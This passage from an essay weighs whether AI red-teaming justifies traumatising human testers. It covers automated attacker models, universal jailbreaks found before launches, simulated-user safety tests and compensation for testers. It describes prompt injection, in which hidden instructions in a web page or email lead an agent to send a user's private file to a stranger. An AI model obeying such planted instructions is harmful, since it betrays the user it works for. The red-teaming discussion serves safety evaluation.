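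The bill did not require content warnings, exposure limits or psychiatric care. Making the vendor solely responsible also would not help a worker whose vendor has gone out of business. If Kenya wants to protect clients from lawsuits, it could first require vendors to carry insurance that pays for workers' treatment even after the vendor closes. Clients would probably bear much of the cost through higher fees, but a moderator could claim on the insurance without proving that a company in California was her employer.

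## Do safety benefits justify exposing red-teamers to trauma?

Courts and insurers decide who pays once work has made someone ill, but not whether a company should have assigned the work in the first place. The usual defense of red-teaming appeals to the people it protects. It has four premises:

1. Red-teaming prevents serious harm to many people.
2. Companies cannot prevent that harm without human testers.
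3. The testers suffer less harm than they prevent.
4. The testers agree to take the risk.

If all four premises are true, a company seems entitled to assign work that will leave some testers with lasting trauma. But red-teaming includes very different jobs. The premises could be true of trying to make a model write malicious software but false of role-playing as a child abuser.

### What testers have found

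Testers sometimes discover faults that nobody had thought to look for. Ahmad and colleagues report that red-teaming of GPT-4o's speech feature revealed cases where the model imitated the user's voice, which OpenAI had not intended. A list of harms written for text chatbots would not have included voice imitation.

Recent testing has been more systematic. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, four private organizations spent over a month looking for universal jailbreaks, or inputs that get a model past its safeguards on many forbidden requests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company dealt with all their findings before launch. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported,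 but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The testers clearly found real faults, but it is harder to say how much safer the public became, since a skilled attacker could look for the next jailbreak.

Those tests were about hacking and biological weapons. The testers read code and technical advice, not the kind of material that made moderators ill. A company therefore cannot use the results to justify exposing other people to descriptions of sexual violence. It would have to show that the disturbing tests themselves prevent serious harm.

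There is less evidence of that. In the system card for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model had become worse in some ways at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. The company says it largely solved the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions it adds to every conversation on its website. Anthropic also reported that in child safety tests, the next version, Fable 5.1, behaved appropriately in 84 percent of long conversations without a system prompt and 100 percent with one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use and from human red-teaming, but it gives no separate result for the red-teamers' requests.

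These figures count bad answers, not injuries. A bad answer hurts someone only if it gets past any filters and the user is harmed by reading it or harms someone else by acting on it. No AI company seems to have published an estimate of how many injuries its red-teaming has prevented.

The harm at stake can be grave. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), a UK government press release, cites figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that gets child abuse images removed from the internet. The charity acted on 426 reports of AI-generated child abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 a year earlier. The number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, but a larger share showed the most severe abuse. Testing could prevent only some of this material. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, AISI expects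 offenders to keep misusing models after release, especially those they can run on their own computers.

### What software can take over

Automated red-teaming used to be a poor substitute for people. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, automated testers often repeated known attacks or produced new ones that did not work.

By July 2026, software was far better than people at one or more red-teaming tasks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models while they learned to resist it. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack succeeded, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original work. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger attacks. On scenarios outside its training, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of cases, compared with 13 percent for human red-teamers.

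The contest was about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to make an AI agent do something its user does not want. Software can easily check whether the agent sent a private file to a stranger, but it is harder to check whether a sympathetic reply would push a suicidal teenager closer to an attempt. OpenAI still uses human red-teamers alongside GPT-Red.

Anthropic has automated the user's role in its tests of long conversations about child safety, self-harm and violent extremism. Experts on its staff describe an imaginary user, including that person's aims and tactics, and one Claude model plays the user while another responds. The experts still read transcripts afterwards. A new set of tests on political manipulation has 16 scenarios, each producing ten conversations. If every conversation included ten messages from the user, a human red-teamer would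 have to write 1,600 messages in character, compared with the 16 descriptions the experts write.

The method does not remove all the exposure. Someone still has to imagine the abuser, and one tester in *AURA* found it comforting to work from a prepared list because someone else had written it. Anthropic continues to hire crowdworkers for adversarial testing, and its system card does not break down their work by subject.

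OpenAI has another method that doesn't require anyone to invent attacks. It takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, has the new model replace the last reply, and uses software to label the results. The company used this method to predict that about 70 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would contain forbidden sexual content, compared with 50 for the previous model. But the method can find only faults that users' past messages trigger.

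People are still needed to check the software's judgments. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), automated judges flagged 312 possible failures, but people who examined them confirmed only 19. For violent material, though, someone may have to read hundreds of disturbing conversations to confirm a handful of failures.

Human judgments can be unreliable. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), people's harm ratings for the same dangerous content differed by as much as 100 points when the wording changed. Adding more untrained reviewers would expose more people to such content without necessarily producing better judgments. A few well-trained reviewers might judge it more reliably while exposing fewer people.

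The best argument for keeping people involved in red-teaming is that software searches only for the harms it has been told to look for. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, accepts that automated attackers beat people on standard tests but points out that developers decide beforehand which harms those tests cover. Academic cryptographers made a similar mistake for about two decades, judging systems by their mathematics. Then a 1993 study of cash machine fraud found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation, mistakes in deployment and abuse of human procedures, none of which better mathematical attacks would have revealed.

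Gaikwad gave a small open model 75 harmful requests from a standard English test, then repeated them in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but it gave 35 in 375 attempts (9.3 percent) in the other languages. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0013), but software did both the translation and the grading, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba results.

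The experiment supports Gaikwad's claim that English-language tests miss harms. It is weaker evidence that finding those harms requires human red-teamers, because software found them once a person thought to test other languages. Gaikwad proposes that people from neglected places extend the list of harms and that software then search for them. Extending the list requires local knowledge, but not the 15 hours a week of harmful content that was the median for red-teamers in *AURA*.

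Companies still need people to decide what to test, explore new kinds of models, and check doubtful results, but they have much less reason to make someone act out the same abusive conversation hundreds of times.

### The extra cases and the extra faults

Even where human testing finds faults that software misses, only those faults help justify the additional exposure. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has 20 testers, each with a 10 percent chance of developing lasting symptoms during a project. The company could instead have software do most of the role-play and rotate people through the rest.

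| | People do all the testing | Software and rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each tester | 10% | 2.5% |
| Expected cases among 20 testers | 2 | 0.5 |
| Serious faults found | 100 | 94 |

The safer plan would find 94 of the original plan's 100 faults, so only the other six can justify the additional illnesses. The company might instead defend the original plan by weighing all 100 faults against two illnesses. The original plan would cause 1.5 more cases of illness than the safer plan, so it would find four more faults for each additional person who becomes ill. If the company's filters would have blocked four of the six additional faults, the original plan's advantage falls to two.

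Whether two faults are worth 1.5 cases depends on what the faults are. A fault that helps someone abuse a child is far more serious than one that produces a crude joke. The company should also ask whether money or time could replace the exposure. It might find the remaining faults by delaying the release for a month and hiring more testers for short periods. The company would lose revenue during the delay, but it cannot count that loss as a danger to the public.

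The risk is unknown, and a company could easily misjudge it from its own experience. If each tester had a 10 percent risk, there would be a 12 percent chance that none of the 20 became ill (0.9^20), so one project without illness would prove little. If the true risk were 1 percent and the safer plan still removed three-quarters of it, the plan would prevent 0.15 cases, compared with 3.75 if the risk were 25 percent. Rotation is also untested.

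### Three precedents for paid risk

Defenders of red-teaming can point to other cases where society lets people risk their health to benefit others. The closest in purpose is the challenge study, in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. *Compensation for cures* (Anomaly and Savulescu, 2019) explains that these studies can sometimes test a vaccine on fewer than 100 people instead of thousands. Similarly, a few red-teamers can expose a model's faults before millions of people use it.

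Challenge studies have strict protections. Researchers screen volunteers, often monitor them as inpatients, and use safer strains of treatable diseases. Grimwade, Savulescu and colleagues (2020), in *Payment in challenge studies*, report that only four participants in modern studies had suffered serious adverse events. An ethics committee considers social value and fair selection as well as risk. Some ethicists also require that injured volunteers be compensated and that studies be open enough for outsiders to monitor. Anomaly and Savulescu broadly accept these rules, although they doubt that experts can determine the right level of risk. With the rules in place, they would let researchers pay any amount.

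The South Korean experiment on prejudice had several of these protections, but commercial red-teaming usually has no committee that could block the work before it starts. Doctors can also reliably cure many of the infections, whereas the moderator in Barcelona was still ill after therapy and medication.

Britain has begun to create something closer to a challenge study for testing whether AI models will produce child abuse images. Developers could not test this directly because making or possessing such images was illegal for everyone, and AISI says most relied on "indirect and imperfect methods". In November 2025 the government proposed letting ministers authorize AI developers and charities to run these tests, with a group of experts helping to design safeguards for security and researchers' wellbeing. It added the proposal to the bill that became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on April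 29, 2026. Authorization lets the government ask whether a test is necessary and who will do it. But supporting researchers' wellbeing is a weaker requirement than limiting their risk, and the protection will depend on the conditions ministers set.

Dangerous public service is another precedent. Firefighters accept risks for strangers, and Mophat Okinyi felt he had done the same when he compared himself to a soldier. In return, governments commonly train firefighters, treat their injuries and pay pensions to those who can no longer work. A freelance red-teamer may get none of this, and a nondisclosure agreement can even prevent her from telling people what she did for them. Unlike firefighters, red-teamers also often work for the company that created the danger by building the model.

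Dangerous commercial work does not have to save lives to be allowed. Anomaly and Savulescu argue that society respects people's choice to mine coal or work on tall buildings if they freely accept the risks, and that the danger of exploitation lies in paying them too little. They want minimum safety rules and minimum extra pay for dangerous work. Pendse and colleagues also treat trauma among red-teamers as a matter of workplace safety, which makes the employer responsible for finding hazards and reducing them as far as possible. They note that the 1911 Triangle factory fire in New York helped win such protections because so many people saw young garment workers die, but trauma among red-teamers is much easier to overlook.

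| Precedent | What makes the risk acceptable | What most red-teaming lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge studies | Social value, a small and treatable risk, independent approval | A measured risk and a committee that can say no |
| Firefighting and military service | Protection of the public, with training and lifelong support | Support after the contract ends |
| Mining and construction | Informed choice, safety rules and pay for danger | Good information and, for contractors, injury insurance |

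Red-teaming resembles a challenge study in its purpose, but companies mostly organize it as ordinary commercial work. That purpose can justify more than ordinary risk only if companies also adopt protections like those of a challenge study. Otherwise they should meet the standards of a dangerous trade, and many do not yet do so for contractors.

### Many small gains against a few grave injuries

Adding up small benefits to many people can make almost any injury to one person look acceptable. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician receiving painful electric shocks while trapped under equipment in a television station. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thought it would be wrong to leave him there, however many people are watching, because no single viewer's disappointment is as serious as his pain. By the same reasoning, a company may not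 cause a tester to develop PTSD in order to keep ten million users from seeing an offensive joke.

This is a good objection to exposing testers to trauma in order to find minor faults. It doesn't apply when a fault could lead to a suicide or the abuse of a child, since a single victim would lose at least as much as the tester. The company should therefore ignore trivial benefits and weigh grave harm to testers only against the grave harms that testing could prevent.

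A harder case is a grave harm that is extremely unlikely for any one person. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and a fault gives each of them a one in 50 million chance of dying by suicide, so two deaths are expected. Beforehand, each user would have little to complain about, while each of 20 testers facing a 10 percent risk of lasting illness would have a very strong complaint. Afterwards, the families of the two people who died would have the stronger complaint. Philosophers disagree about whether to compare complaints before or after the harm occurs. If only the risks beforehand matter, two predictable deaths count for almost nothing because nobody knows who will die, which is an awkward result. But if the deaths count in full, so should the illnesses of the two testers expected to become ill, even though nobody knows who they will be either.

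### Who bears the risk and who profits

Red-teaming can do more good than harm overall and still be unfair if poor people take the risk and richer people get the benefit. Kim and colleagues warn that when companies put technical efficiency before testers' welfare, they deepen the inequality between the people who design AI and those who evaluate it. Anomaly and Savulescu recommend higher pay, which would address underpayment but not the complaint about the company in China where managers gave pornography tests to the women they thought least likely to quit, because a raise would not change why managers chose them.

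Gaikwad's argument makes this problem harder, because if companies need testers from places that developers neglect, they will recruit in countries where good jobs are scarce. Companies could reduce the unfairness by hiring these testers to decide which harms to test and what counts as a failure, as well as to write abusive prompts. They could also assign some of the disturbing work to permanent staff in rich countries on the same terms as the contractors. If engineers at headquarters refused those terms, that would be a good reason to doubt that contractors elsewhere accept them freely.

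Red-teaming also benefits companies commercially. Gillespie and colleagues point out that the first company to make its AI behave reliably could capture the market, and that business customers want chatbots that do not invent facts. Companies also use red-teaming to reassure investors and governments. OpenAI, for example, featured it prominently when it announced its video model Sora in 2024. Some critics call the practice "security theater", meaning that it makes a product look safe without making it much safer.

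Red-teaming can benefit the public even when a company does it for profit, just as passengers benefit when airlines make money by avoiding crashes. The problem arises when a company cites public safety to justify a test that mainly protects its brand. Preventing a retailer's chatbot from swearing at customers, for example, does not justify harming anyone's mental health. One way to distinguish the two kinds of test is to look at what the company does with the faults testers find. Its appeal to public safety is credible if it fixes dangerous faults even when this delays a launch, but not if it leaves testers' reports unread until after the launch.

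The company also chooses how much danger there is to test for. Some of the disturbing tests would be unnecessary if it did not offer realistic images of people, or if it removed sexual material from the training data. It may reply that customers want the feature and that a less careful rival would provide it anyway. Those may be good reasons to sell the feature, but the testers then take some of their risk for the sake of a product, and the company should treat that part of the risk as a business cost.

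### What a ban would cost

Banning the work would also do harm. Red-teamers could lose their jobs, as some of the Nairobi labelers did when Sama ended its OpenAI work. Users might be less safe, because without testers, the first people to discover a dangerous fault could be teenagers who never agreed to the risk and receive no pay or counseling. Britain changed its law on child abuse images because the old one hindered safety testing.

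This is a strong argument against a ban but a much weaker one against reducing exposure. In the invented example, the safer plan keeps all 20 testers and still finds 94 faults. The company could use software for most of the role-play, pay the testers the same amount, and give them other work, such as designing tests or checking milder results. The testers would lose income only if the company kept the savings from automation.

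A company might say that it can't afford safer working conditions for 20 testers and would have to employ only ten. Those ten would be safer, and the other ten would lose their jobs. Neither outcome is clearly fairer, but the company should not assume that the people who lost their jobs would have preferred the risk. It could ask them, and offer severance pay so that their answer does not depend entirely on whether they can pay next month's rent.

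### Conditions for exposing testers

The argument for exposure can succeed, but only for particular tests and only on conditions that correspond to the weak points in its premises.

The company first has to show that the exposure is necessary. It should name the serious harm it is trying to prevent, try automated methods and existing material, and explain what people could find that these would miss. Someone outside the product team should be able to reject this justification. The company should justify the exposure again with each new generation of software, because a test that needed people in 2024 may not need them now.

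The company then has to reduce the remaining risk by having testers spend fewer hours in character, showing each disturbing result to fewer people, and ending the test once further attempts stop revealing new faults. It should also measure testers' health before, during and after the work, and an independent body should have the power to stop a project if too many testers become ill. Without such monitoring, a company cannot honestly claim that the harm to testers is smaller than the benefit.

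Testers need to know what they will have to read and imagine, and they need to be able to stop without losing earned pay or their next assignment. A good cause does not remove these requirements. It may make refusal harder, if a manager tells a reluctant tester that children will suffer because of her.

Fair pay should cover the unpleasantness and the risk as well as the time. The public seems to agree, at least in medicine. Grimwade and colleagues surveyed 264 people in Britain, and 92 percent agreed that payment for challenge studies should reflect the risk and that anyone harmed should receive more. Among the study's 36 experts, 28 percent agreed, while 46 percent supported paying for actual harm but not for risk. Grimwade and colleagues suggest setting the premium by what other jobs pay for similar risks or by the value governments put on preventing a death. Both methods need an estimate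 of the risk, and red-teaming doesn't have one yet.

Finally, the company has to pay for treatment and lost income when symptoms last longer than the contract. Suppose this costs $60,000 per case. With two expected cases among 20 testers, the company would need to set aside $120,000, or $6,000 per tester. Under the safer plan it would need $30,000, or $1,500 per tester. It could spend up to $90,000 on automation and rotation without increasing its total costs, even before counting the suffering prevented. The money for treatment and lost income should be in a separate fund or insurance policy, in case the vendor closes.
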